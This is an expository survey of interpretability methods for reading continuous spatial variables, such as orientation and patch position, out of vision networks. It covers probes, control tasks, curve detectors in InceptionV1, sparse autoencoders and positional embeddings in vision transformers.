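# Reading position and direction out of vision networks as continuous values

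## Spatial variables, probes and the tests of a readout

A vision network is a neural network that takes images or video as input. Engineers train these networks to label photographs, answer questions about a scene or guide a robot. Training specifies only the output for each input, and in between the network computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out what information those numbers carry. Much of it looks for things with names, such as stripes or wheels. Spatial quantities, such as the distance to a wall or the heading of a car, are different because they vary continuously, so no list of names can cover all their values.

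A researcher can often compute a spatial quantity accurately from a network's internal numbers. High accuracy shows less than one might expect about whether the network represents the quantity, in the sense of relying on it in its own later computation.

### Networks and activations

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The activation of an input (or part of one) at a given layer is the vector of numbers the network computes for it there. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an image or video into activations.

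Most encoders follow one of two designs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and each filter produces a map of its responses. A value in an early layer therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. Even its first layer can mix information from all the patches. Because nothing in this design favours local structure, *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether a transformer develops a code for edge orientation like the one in the brain's first visual area.

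Averaging the vectors from all places in an image gives a single short activation for the whole image, but discards much of the information about where things are. That information is kept if the vectors are joined end to end, though the result is much longer. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) joined the vectors from the encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, and got about 3.4 million numbers per input.

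### From named concepts to measured values

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors as a way to find a named concept inside a network. Suppose the concept is "striped". The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, feeds both to the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side. To see whether stripes matter for the output "zebra", one takes the derivative of the zebra score $h$ along that direction,

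$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation for picture $x$, and counts the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. Any two sets of pictures yield some vector, even two random sets. So Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep only concepts whose score differs consistently from one half.

The method needs a yes-or-no property, but pathologists grade breast cancer tissue partly by the size of the cell nuclei, and "large" has no natural cut-off. For breast cancer slides, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the classifier with a least-squares regression. They measured the average nuclear area $c$ in each image, then found the vector $v$ for which $v \cdot f(x)$ comes closest to $c$. This regression concept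 vector points towards larger nuclei, and the same derivative as before gives the sensitivity of the tumour prediction to nuclear size. But the fit for one shape measure, the Euler coefficient, varied so much from run to run that they suspected its vectors were random directions.

Regression doesn't require a conceptual vocabulary (a list of categories with examples of each), but the researcher still chooses which variable to read out, such as size, and how to express it, such as by area rather than diameter. For a spatial variable, the choices include the units, the origin and the frame of reference (a car's heading can be relative to north, the road or the camera). A linear readout can succeed for one choice and fail for another that carries the same information. For example, it can succeed for distance and fail for inverse distance, because neither is a linear function of the other.

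### The shapes of spatial variables

The coordinates also have to match the shape of the variable, meaning which values lie next to which. Depth varies along a line and an object's position in a picture varies over a plane, and ordinary regression handles both. A heading is a circular variable, so 359° lies next to 1°. A direction in three-dimensional space, such as the direction of gravity relative to the camera, corresponds to a point on a sphere. Two angles can describe it, but longitude is undefined at the poles, so the three coordinates of a unit vector make a better target. The movement of a camera through a fixed scene is a rigid motion with six degrees of freedom, three for translation and three for rotation.

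### Fitting and scoring a probe

A probe is a small model that a researcher fits to predict a variable from the activations of a network, leaving the network itself unchanged. The value it computes is a readout. Many probes are linear, and the usual way to fit one is ridge regression. With $a_i$ for the activation on input $i$ and $y_i$ for the measured value (or vector of values), ridge regression picks the weights $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

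$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W a_i - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

If the rows of matrices $A$ and $Y$ hold the activations and targets with their means subtracted, the solution is $W = Y^\top A\,(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}$. The $\lambda$ term keeps the weights small, which matters here because the weights far outnumber the examples. Gopinath and colleagues had 180 pictures in each LLaVA-OneVision set and fitted 3.4 million weights on 80% of them, or 144. With so few examples, ordinary least squares can generally fit any targets perfectly, including shuffled ones, so only data outside the fit can show whether the probe found a real relationship between activations and targets.

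Two numbers summarise the result. The share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect readouts $\hat y_i$, 0 for always guessing the mean $\bar y$ and negative for anything worse. Mean absolute error is the average of $|\hat y_i - y_i|$, in the variable's own units. It is worth having both, because $R^2$ depends on how widely the test values spread. Take a position probe with a root-mean-square error of 5 cm. If the test positions spread evenly over a metre, $R^2$ is about 0.97. If they spread over 20 cm, the same errors give 0.25.

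This recipe fails for angles when the target is the raw number of degrees. A picture at 359° and the same picture at 1° are nearly identical, so their activations are too, and any smooth readout must give almost the same number for both. But the targets are 358 apart, so squared error pulls the readout toward their average, 180°, which is the opposite of the right direction.

The remedy is to predict a point on the unit circle. One regression predicts $\sin\theta$, another predicts $\cos\theta$, and the two-argument arctangent recovers the angle:

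$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\hat s, \hat c).$$

Outputs of (0.10, 0.95) give $\operatorname{atan2}(0.10, 0.95) \approx 6°$. The point doesn't have to lie exactly on the circle, since its length (here about 0.955) drops out. A length near zero is a warning, though: ridge regression shrinks uncertain predictions towards the mean, and the mean of evenly spread angles is the centre of the circle. The error has to go the short way round as well,

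$$e = \min(|\hat\theta - \theta|,\; 360° - |\hat\theta - \theta|),$$

so that a readout of 6° for a true angle of 358° is off by 8° and not by 352°. If the true angles are uniform and the readout has nothing to do with them, $e$ spreads evenly between 0° and 180°, and the chance error is 90°.

*Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) measured how the encoding of the angle affects error, using networks trained for the task rather than probes on frozen networks. Across sixteen architectures, the median error was 2.55° with sine and cosine outputs and 15.42° with a single angle output, even though the single-angle version already used a loss that measured error the short way around the circle. For Swin Base, the errors were 2.31° and 78.87°, respectively.

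Lines and gratings look the same after half a turn, so their orientation repeats every 180°. One therefore doubles the angle, fits a regression to predict $(\sin 2\theta, \cos 2\theta)$, and halves the angle given by the predictions $\hat s$ and $\hat c$, so that $\hat\theta = \tfrac12 \operatorname{atan2}(\hat s, \hat c)$. The largest possible error is 90°, and the average error at chance is 45°.

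### How much the researcher has to know

All of this assumes a measured value for every input, but a researcher can work with less information. If the angles of objects in a picture are unknown, the researcher can still rotate the picture by 30° and require the readout to rise by 30°, using known relations between inputs as supervision. If only the shape of the variable is known, for instance that it is a circle, the researcher can look for a part of activation space in which the inputs form a ring.

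Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six, set out a framework that covers both supervised probes and label-free searches. A feature is a map from inputs to some space, such as a line for an object's horizontal position or a sphere for the direction of gravity, and one searches for the feature $f$ that minimises a loss. The loss is $\sum (f(x) - c(x))^2$ when labels $c(x)$ are available; otherwise it is the sum of squared violations of equations that the variable must satisfy across related inputs.

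With less supervision, more about the readout is left undetermined. The 30° rule fixes the angle only up to a constant, because a readout that is 10° too high everywhere also satisfies it. The shape alone doesn't even determine which direction around the circle is positive. Another natural quantity may satisfy the same equations, and Hänni recommends thinking of such quantities in advance and adding properties that they lack. The advantage of less supervision is that the readout isn't fitted to the numbers later used to check it.

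A sparse autoencoder uses no spatial information at all. It is a second network that a researcher trains to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. It computes feature strengths $z$ and rebuilds the activation from them,

$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises $\lVert \hat x - x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, and the second term pushes most of the strengths to zero. Mohan and colleagues trained one with 2,048 features for each transformer layer they studied and then looked for features that prefer particular orientations. The selective ones typically respond across a band of angles, with a half-width between 15° and 40°. An exact angle therefore has to come from the pattern across several features.

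### Testing a readout

The minimum test is accuracy on held-out data, which played no part in the fit. A variable that passes is decodable. The strength of this result depends on how similar the held-out data are to the fitting data. Gopinath and colleagues rotated each picture in steps of 1° and held out a random fifth of the rotated pictures, so most test pictures had a copy in the fitting set that differed by only 1°. Their average errors, all below 3°, show that the angle can be decoded for a picture that was included in the fit at other angles, but give little evidence that it can be decoded for a new picture.

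A good score can also come from the probe's capacity to memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this for language by giving every distinct word a random tag and training probes to predict the tag from the activations of the language model ELMo. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising words, so its accuracy on the real task should be compared with its accuracy on the control. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two selectivity. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2%, against 71.2% on the control, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3%, against 92.8% on the control, a gap of 4.5 points.

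For continuous targets, $R^2$ or mean absolute error can replace accuracy. The obvious control, shuffling the angles among the images, mainly catches leaks between fitting and test data. No probe can predict freshly shuffled angles on new images, so the control's held-out $R^2$ will almost automatically be around zero or below. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this pattern on a parity task, with labels shuffled across whole sequences. Average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, against a baseline of 50%.

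Hewitt and Liang's version is more demanding because words recur in the test data, so a probe can score well by memorising them. In pictures, the object or the scene usually recurs. A comparable control would assign each object one random angle and keep it for every picture of that object. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a paper on language models that reason step by step, uses two controls that would adapt well. One gives all states at the same position in the reasoning chain the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels, but only among states at the same position. The visual counterpart of the second would shuffle angles only among pictures of the same object, and a probe that clearly beats it must be reading more than the object's identity.

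*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that random labels can't already be in the activations. Its probe reached 74.48% on random word tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although a separate comparison in the paper suggested that this probe was the most selective. The objection seems right within limits, because a tag tied to a word can be recovered from any representation that identifies the word. A high control score therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the tags entirely by itself.

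High selectivity can also mislead, because a readout may rely on an artifact that varies with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but controlled experiments by Woehrer show that this is too strong for images. Photographs stored as JPEG files carry a faint grid of 8×8-pixel blocks, which rotates with the photograph. One of Woehrer's networks had an error of 2.84° on rotated test photographs. Saving the same views again as JPEG, which lays a new upright grid over the tilted one, raised the error to 24.45°. Shuffled labels cannot expose this reliance on the grid, because the grid does track the angle. Any experiment that rotates stored photographs is open to the same leak.

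Other controls replace the network. A probe on raw pixels shows what is available before any processing, and a probe on an untrained network with random weights shows what the architecture provides without training. For the striped test patterns of Mohan and colleagues, the result of the pixel control can be worked out on paper. Their set contains the exact negative of every pattern, with the same orientation but light and dark exchanged. A linear readout of the pixels gives each such pair outputs that average to the same constant, whatever the orientation, so it can't beat guessing the mean. Probes on the transformers' activations had an $R^2$ above 0.95 at every layer tested, so the encoders had made orientation linearly available. This doesn't show that training was responsible, because an untrained network is also nonlinear.

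The same experiments show that orientation can be decodable from a network's activations without being prominent in them. Mohan and colleagues compared pairs of patterns and correlated the difference in orientation with the dissimilarity of the activations. In AIMv2, this correlation collapsed within the first tenth of the network's depth, but the probes still read the orientation almost perfectly.

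Transfer to new objects is a harder test than a random split. Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, used 220 pictures of albatrosses to fit a probe for the apparent size of an object at one layer of InceptionV3, a convolutional network. $R^2$ was 0.84 on other albatrosses, 0.67 on kites (the birds) and 0.09 on racing cars. They then added a penalty that forces most weights to exactly zero, which left about 40 of 1,280 dimensions in use. The albatross score hardly changed, but the score for cars rose to 0.56. So very different objects share part of the code for size, and the unrestricted probe had relied heavily on the part they don't share. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests transfer by keeping each object entirely on one side of the split. Values can also be held out, for example by leaving every angle between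 90° and 120° out of the fit.

A readout should also change correctly when the input does. This property is equivariance: transforming the input changes the readout by a known rule. Rotating an image by $\alpha$ should turn the pair of outputs by $\alpha$,

$$\sin(\theta + \alpha) = \sin\theta\cos\alpha + \cos\theta\sin\alpha,$$

and likewise for the cosine. For a variable on a line the rule is a shift, and Andrearczyk and colleagues accordingly model enlargement as a step along the regression vector. The test needs no labels, and it can expose a readout that depends on something merely correlated with the variable, such as a skyline that happens to go with certain headings. It adds little if the researcher produced the fitting data with that very transformation.

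The tests so far don't show what the network does with the variable. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the network's own output. The simplest such intervention deletes the probe's direction $v$, but *Refit the Probe* contends that deleting a single direction is no test of necessity. A network may carry the variable along several directions, so we learn little from an unchanged output unless a probe refitted after the deletion also fails. Steering, which sets the represented variable to a chosen value, allows a more precise prediction. After a steer of 30° in heading, the model's answers about heading should move by 30° and its answers about colour should not change.

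### When a readout counts as a representation

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property.

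Harding proposes an experiment for each condition. The information condition is met if some probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set. To test for use, the experimenter reduces the information in an activation, as judged by every plausible probe, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because the same numbers carry many properties at once, so Harding proposes training probes for the other properties too and requiring their predictions to stay roughly the same. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter takes a case in which the network fails, moves the activation towards the true value, and checks whether the output improves.

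Held-out accuracy tests whether an activation carries information, and controls and transfer help to show that this information concerns the variable rather than the object or the file format. Harding also uses control tasks to narrow down which probes could plausibly stand in for the way later layers read the activation, assuming those layers don't memorise. Equivariance is also evidence only of information, since a formula applied from outside the network can change in exactly the right way on activations that the rest of the network ignores. Only interventions test whether the network uses the information, and only correcting the network's mistakes tests directly for misrepresentation. Harding states the conditions for a finite set of labels. With a continuous variable, the output should move by an amount that matches the size of the correction, for example from a readout of 40° to the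 true 70°.

Some accounts don't require all three conditions. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, requires that a part of the model be active when the concept is present, and that removing or manipulating that part change the concept's role in the prediction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation condition on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so a list of diagnostic criteria can do without it. That may be right about the definition, but misrepresentation still seems worth testing for with spatial variables. When a network answers correctly, its answer agrees with both the internal value and the world, so one can't tell which of them the answer depends on. If the internal heading is off by 30° and the answer is off by the same 30°, the answer has followed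 the internal value.

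## Curve orientation in a convolutional network

The earliest case needs no probe, because each readout is a single number that the network already computes. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Researchers call each of its filters a unit, or neuron. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies ten units in an early layer, 3b, that respond to curved lines and edges. Each unit responds most strongly to curves facing one direction, and together the ten roughly cover all directions.

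Nobody fitted weights to the angles, so no probe could have memorised them. The risk is that a unit's activation tracks something other than curves, such as round objects. The network is long out of date, but the range of checks for this problem is still a useful standard.

Unlike a straight line, a curve has an inside and an outside, so its orientation repeats only after 360° and the angle does not need to be doubled.

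### What makes a unit fire

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives seven arguments that these units detect curves. One is feature visualisation, in which the researcher adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a unit's activation as large as possible. For the curve units this always produces curves, even with an extra term that rewards images for differing from one another. Many of the photographs that activate one of the units, 3b:379, most strongly show clocks, which contain curves. An optimised image contains only what raises the activation, so this result rules out the explanation that the unit detects clocks and responds to curves only incidentally. It gives little evidence about weaker responses, because the optimisation looks only for the strongest one.

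Before the ReLU step, which sets negative values to zero, the activation of 3b:379 averages about −200, and the unit fires in just 11% of cases. Cammarata and colleagues sampled photographs from the dataset across the range of activations. Those with the highest activations showed clean curves in the preferred orientation, and those with lower positive activations showed curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Photographs with activations around zero showed straight lines and some curves about 45° off, and those with the most negative activations showed curves turned further than that. The activation therefore falls gradually as the angle moves away from the preferred one.

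Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve (a curve more than 45° from the preferred orientation). At high activations, the labels agreed well with the unit's response. But high activations are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves would come from the much larger number that activate the unit weakly or not at all. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and gave no figure for the share of curves that the unit detects.

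Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each activation level $a$ by its probability, $a \cdot p(a)$, to get its contribution to the unit's average output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of that output. They suggest that the remaining 45% comes from missed curves and noise. Before the ReLU, a 3b activation is a weighted sum of activations in the layer below, so multiplying each of those by its weight shows exactly what contributed. Pictures of these contributions revealed faint curves in many images where the labeller had missed them. I think this plausibly explains part of the gap, but 55% is still a modest figure for a claim that the unit has no meaningful second function. The photographs do rule out a common second stimulus that excites the unit strongly.

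For finer control, the team drew curves, varying orientation and curvature separately. The most effective curves raised unit activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference, which rules out a preference for some texture or shade common in photographs of round things. Drawing each curve afresh at its own angle also avoids the problem that Woehrer found with rotated JPEG files.

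A unit might still respond to any shape with an edge in the right direction. To check this, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. The unit responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the corner most resembled that curve. Each step of rounding the corner raised the peak response further. Edges therefore account for only part of the response.

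In the same drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. A smooth tuning curve, which plots a unit's response against the angle, therefore describes the overall trend fairly well but predicts the response to any single image less reliably.

### How the family covers the circle

Cammarata and colleagues compared the ten units by rotating photographs that excite one of them and recording the responses of all ten. Each unit's tuning curve has a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response fades, the next one's grows. This pattern rules out the possibility that the units respond to unrelated shapes. The experiment also tests equivariance, because rotating the image moves the activity from one unit to the next in a predictable order.

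The preferred orientations cover the circle unevenly, with two large gaps on one side and smaller gaps on the opposite side. Some other units, which the team named double curve detectors, respond to curves in two orientations and partly fill the gaps.

Curve units also occur in the layers before 3b, where they also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The team calls these weak responses echoes, and they are gone in 3b. Units in the next layer, 4a, are harder to interpret. One looks like a curve detector with odd extra responses but turns out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes another oriented family in InceptionV1, whose units respond where fine detail changes to coarse detail. Olah and colleagues also saw curve units in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, though they call their evidence for such similarities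 across networks anecdotal.

### Evidence from the weights

The remaining three arguments concern how the network builds and uses the units. A 3b curve unit gets its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer below. The weights from an early curve detector to a 3b unit form a 5×5 grid. If the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve, so the 3b unit adds up evidence for short pieces of curve at each point along the arc. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The whole pattern rotates with each 3b unit's preferred orientation.

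The weights apply to every input, so this evidence about implementation tells us more than testing additional images would. It rules out the possibility that the units fire because of some unrelated mechanism that merely coincides with curves in the images tested. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of firing, although they don't understand the role of many small weights.

Units in later layers that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve units, with weights that fit the shape each one responds to. A circle unit, for example, has weights for differently oriented curves at different places around the circle's rim. Curve orientation is therefore not a by-product that the rest of the network ignores, which goes some way towards meeting Harding's second condition for representation, that the system uses the information.

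It doesn't measure how much the final classification depends on the curve units. A more direct test would set those units to a false angle and check for a matching error in a circle unit or in the network's output. None of the seven arguments, as Olah and colleagues describe them, includes such a test, so Harding's third condition, misrepresentation, remains largely untested here.

The last argument uses a replacement circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set every weight of a network by hand, without training, according to their account of how curve detection works. They then showed the same drawn curves to this network and the trained one, and the artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This rules out a plausible account that lacks an essential step, because such an account wouldn't produce working detectors.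 Showing that the two networks compute the response in the same way also requires inspecting the weights directly, because different weights can produce similar tuning curves.

### From ten responses to one angle

Determining a curve's angle takes several units, because a single unit's response is ambiguous. If a unit prefers 72° and responds at two thirds of its maximum, the curve may lie on either side of 72°, or it may lie exactly at 72° but be faint.

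One way to combine them is to treat each unit as an arrow pointing in its preferred direction $\phi_i$, with a length equal to its response $r_i$, and add the arrows:

$$\hat\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum_i r_i \sin\phi_i,\; \sum_i r_i \cos\phi_i\Big).$$

Neuroscientists call the sum a population vector, and Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) used it to study how the brain represents the direction of movement. It is mathematically the same as the sine-and-cosine readout in the previous section, except that the weights come from the tuning curves rather than a regression.

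Take an idealised family of ten units with preferred directions 36° apart and Gaussian tuning curves with a standard deviation of 25°. For a curve at 50°, four units respond noticeably:

| Preferred direction | Response | Response × cosine | Response × sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 36° | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 72° | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 108° | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sum | | 1.02 | 1.21 |

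The readout is $\operatorname{atan2}(1.21, 1.02) \approx 50°$, although no unit prefers 50°. If the curve is fainter and all the responses halve, the arrow gets shorter but its direction stays the same. An echo at exactly 180° would also shorten the arrow without turning it.

Suppose a researcher gives each unit a name, such as "curve at 36°" or "curve at 72°", and reports the most active one. Every curve between 18° and 54° then gets the same name. The error reaches 18° and averages 9° for evenly spread angles, and the reported name changes abruptly as a curve rotates steadily. The names also don't show that 36° is next to 72° and far from 216°. The ratio between neighbouring responses gives the exact angle, but someone reading the names would see two concepts that are both somewhat present.

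A gap in the set of detectors also shifts the readout. Without the 72° unit, the sums in the example fall to 0.81 and 0.57, and the readout drops from 50° to 35°. A fitted regression could partly correct for uneven spacing by giving more weight to the units beside the gap, but it would be better to find out whether the network really lacks a detector there.

The vector sum is a formula that researchers apply from outside the network. The weights show that later units use curve responses at particular places and orientations, but this doesn't imply that the network ever computes the angle as a single number.

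### The missing detectors

Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for detectors in the gaps in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. An autoencoder feature is a direction in activation space that can involve many units, so it can reveal a detector that no single unit implements. This approach draws on the idea of superposition, which is that a network may store more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Each unit would then respond to several unrelated things.

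Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. The sampling favoured positions with large activations, because most positions show background and have small activations. For layer 3b, Gorton trained only on the branch with 5×5 filters, where earlier work had found the curve detectors. Gorton then tested the features on the same kind of synthetic curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded most strongly to orientations between those units' peaks.

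So at least some of the gaps were in the list of units, not in what the layer represents. One of the double curve units, 3b:359, is further evidence of this. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve features with different orientations and one feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the remaining double feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double feature's maximum activation fell, and those of the two single-curve features rose. This is consistent with Gorton's suspicion, though a stronger penalty might also split a feature that the network treats as one.

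Gorton describes the paper as a very early report built on examples. The choice of a single branch also mattered more than expected. In later autoencoders trained on all of layer 3b, even the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there, so the original setup would have missed some features. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated in that branch. The paper also includes no test of whether the new features affect the network's output.

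### Separate features or samples from a curve

If an autoencoder can add curve detectors between the known ones, a larger one might keep adding more, and their number might then reflect the size of the autoencoder more than anything in the network. Alternatively, the activations for curves of every orientation may form one continuous closed loop, with each detector covering a stretch of it. Researchers call such a continuous shape a manifold.

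Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that one can probably also describe any such manifold as a collection of one-dimensional features. Continuity is a reason to prefer the manifold description. For example, if a network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the values between the named days seem to be meaningful in that network. The curve units look continuous by this standard, because intermediate angles produce intermediate patterns.

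Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a plain circle. With 4, 8 or 24 features available, the autoencoders divided the same circle into correspondingly finer arcs. One can see why from the penalty on feature strengths. Suppose neighbouring features point $\delta$ apart and the target is a vector of length 1 halfway between two of them. To rebuild it exactly, the two strengths must add up to

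$$\frac{1}{\cos(\delta/2)},$$

which is 1.41 for 4 evenly spaced features, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. Four features can already rebuild every point, but more features make the penalty smaller. The finer division comes entirely from the training objective, since nothing about the circle singles out 24 directions.

The result changed when the points also varied in length, as activations do when a feature can be weak or strong. Extra features then stopped helping at roughly twice the number of dimensions, which would be about four for a flat circle. A plausible reason is that a fixed threshold can no longer isolate a narrow arc, because a long vector pointing slightly the wrong way can produce the same input as a short one pointing exactly the right way. Real curves do vary in strength, but ten units with narrow tuning curves trace a loop that bends through up to ten dimensions, so their limit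 could be near twenty. Gorton's extra detectors are therefore compatible with both descriptions.

Michaud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on layer 3b of InceptionV1. A meaningful fraction of the features pointed in almost the same direction as another feature. The autoencoder may have divided a manifold finely, or it may only have learned duplicate features, which the penalty hardly discourages. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

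*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison with curve detectors, in a study of how a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. Ten features have smooth, overlapping tuning curves over the count. The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A reconstruction from the ten features alone closely follows this curve, with slight kinks near the features' own directions, as would be expected when approximating a smooth curve from a few of its points.

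A linear probe for the count had an $R^2$ of 0.985, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. They also intervened on the activations, a kind of test missing from the seven arguments about curves. Within the six dimensions, they replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, and this changed where the model broke the line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues also grouped autoencoder features to find circles in language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*), and moving an activation around a circle changed the output predictably.

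Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features acts as a coordinate system for the whole shape. In shattering, each feature covers its own piece of the shape, with little overlap. Dilution is between the two. Many partly redundant features cover the shape together, and no small group of them can describe it. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they mostly found dilution, and they needed far more features to reconstruct a manifold well than the manifold had dimensions. For calendar years, some features responded to a particular final digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others represented the decade.

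Labels can easily hide such a structure. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a companion piece from Goodfire, where much of this research took place, shows one feature labelled as cold weather and its effects and another as extreme heat and its effects. Both labels are accurate, but the features belong to opposite ends of one temperature manifold. Bhalla and colleagues recover such groups by looking at which features fire together or exclude one another. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked poorly in their comparison, and they regard the whole procedure as a workaround.

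These results make the continuous description more likely for curves too, but they don't settle it. Each of the ten units in InceptionV1 passes through its own ReLU, so the division into ten is part of the network's own computation. The extra detectors are autoencoder features and have no ReLUs of their own in the network. Training autoencoders with different dictionary sizes would be a useful test of them. Gurnee and colleagues found their count features again in dictionaries of different sizes, with some splitting, whereas the features on the toy circle multiplied as the dictionary grew. If Gorton's detectors kept the same preferred orientations in larger dictionaries, that would suggest those angles come from the network. If the orientations crowded closer together instead, the particular angles would be a product of the autoencoder.

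## Patch position in vision transformers

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that the activations of convolutional networks carry information about position, even though a network such as InceptionV1 applies the same filters everywhere in an image. They froze two ImageNet classifiers and trained a single small convolution to turn the activations into a map that brightens steadily from left to right. On new photographs, the rank correlation between the output and this target was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 for the same readout trained on raw pixels. The readout also worked on plain white images, so it didn't rely on the content of the scene. They traced the information to zero padding, the border of zeros that these networks add around an image so that the filters can run up to its edge.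 Removing the padding from VGG16 cut the correlation to 0.38. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, later concluded that convolutional networks can't encode position at all without padding.

### How a transformer gets position

A vision transformer has no padding, and its basic operation takes no account of position. Each of its layers, called blocks, first mixes information between patches by attention and then processes each patch separately. For attention, the block computes three vectors from each patch's activation: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Patch $i$ then receives the weighted sum

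$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weights depend only on what the patches contain. If one shuffles the patches, each of them ends up with the same activation as before. Two identical blue patches also get identical activations, even if one shows sky at the top and the other shows water at the bottom.

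A network can still classify photographs fairly well without a position signal. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer and trained one version without any position signal. That version scored 61.4% on ImageNet with five labelled examples per class, against about 64% for versions with a position signal. A patch's content gives some clues to its position, since sky tends to be at the top. *Active Spatial Guidance* (2026) replaces the position signal with a side task in which the network learns to predict each patch's coordinates. But most designs supply position directly, in one of two ways.

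An absolute embedding gives the patch at row $r$ and column $c$ a learned vector $p_{r,c}$, which the network adds to the patch's activation once, before the first block. These vectors contain no information about the layout when training starts. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches have similar vectors, and so do patches in the same row or column.

A rotary embedding adds nothing to the activation. As Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, explain, it rotates the queries and keys inside attention instead. Take one pair of dimensions and treat the two numbers as a single complex number. For a query in column $n$ and a key in column $m$, the rotation multiplies them by $e^{in\theta}$ and $e^{im\theta}$, and their contribution to the attention score becomes

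$$\operatorname{Re}\!\left[q\,\bar{k}\,e^{i(n-m)\theta}\right],$$

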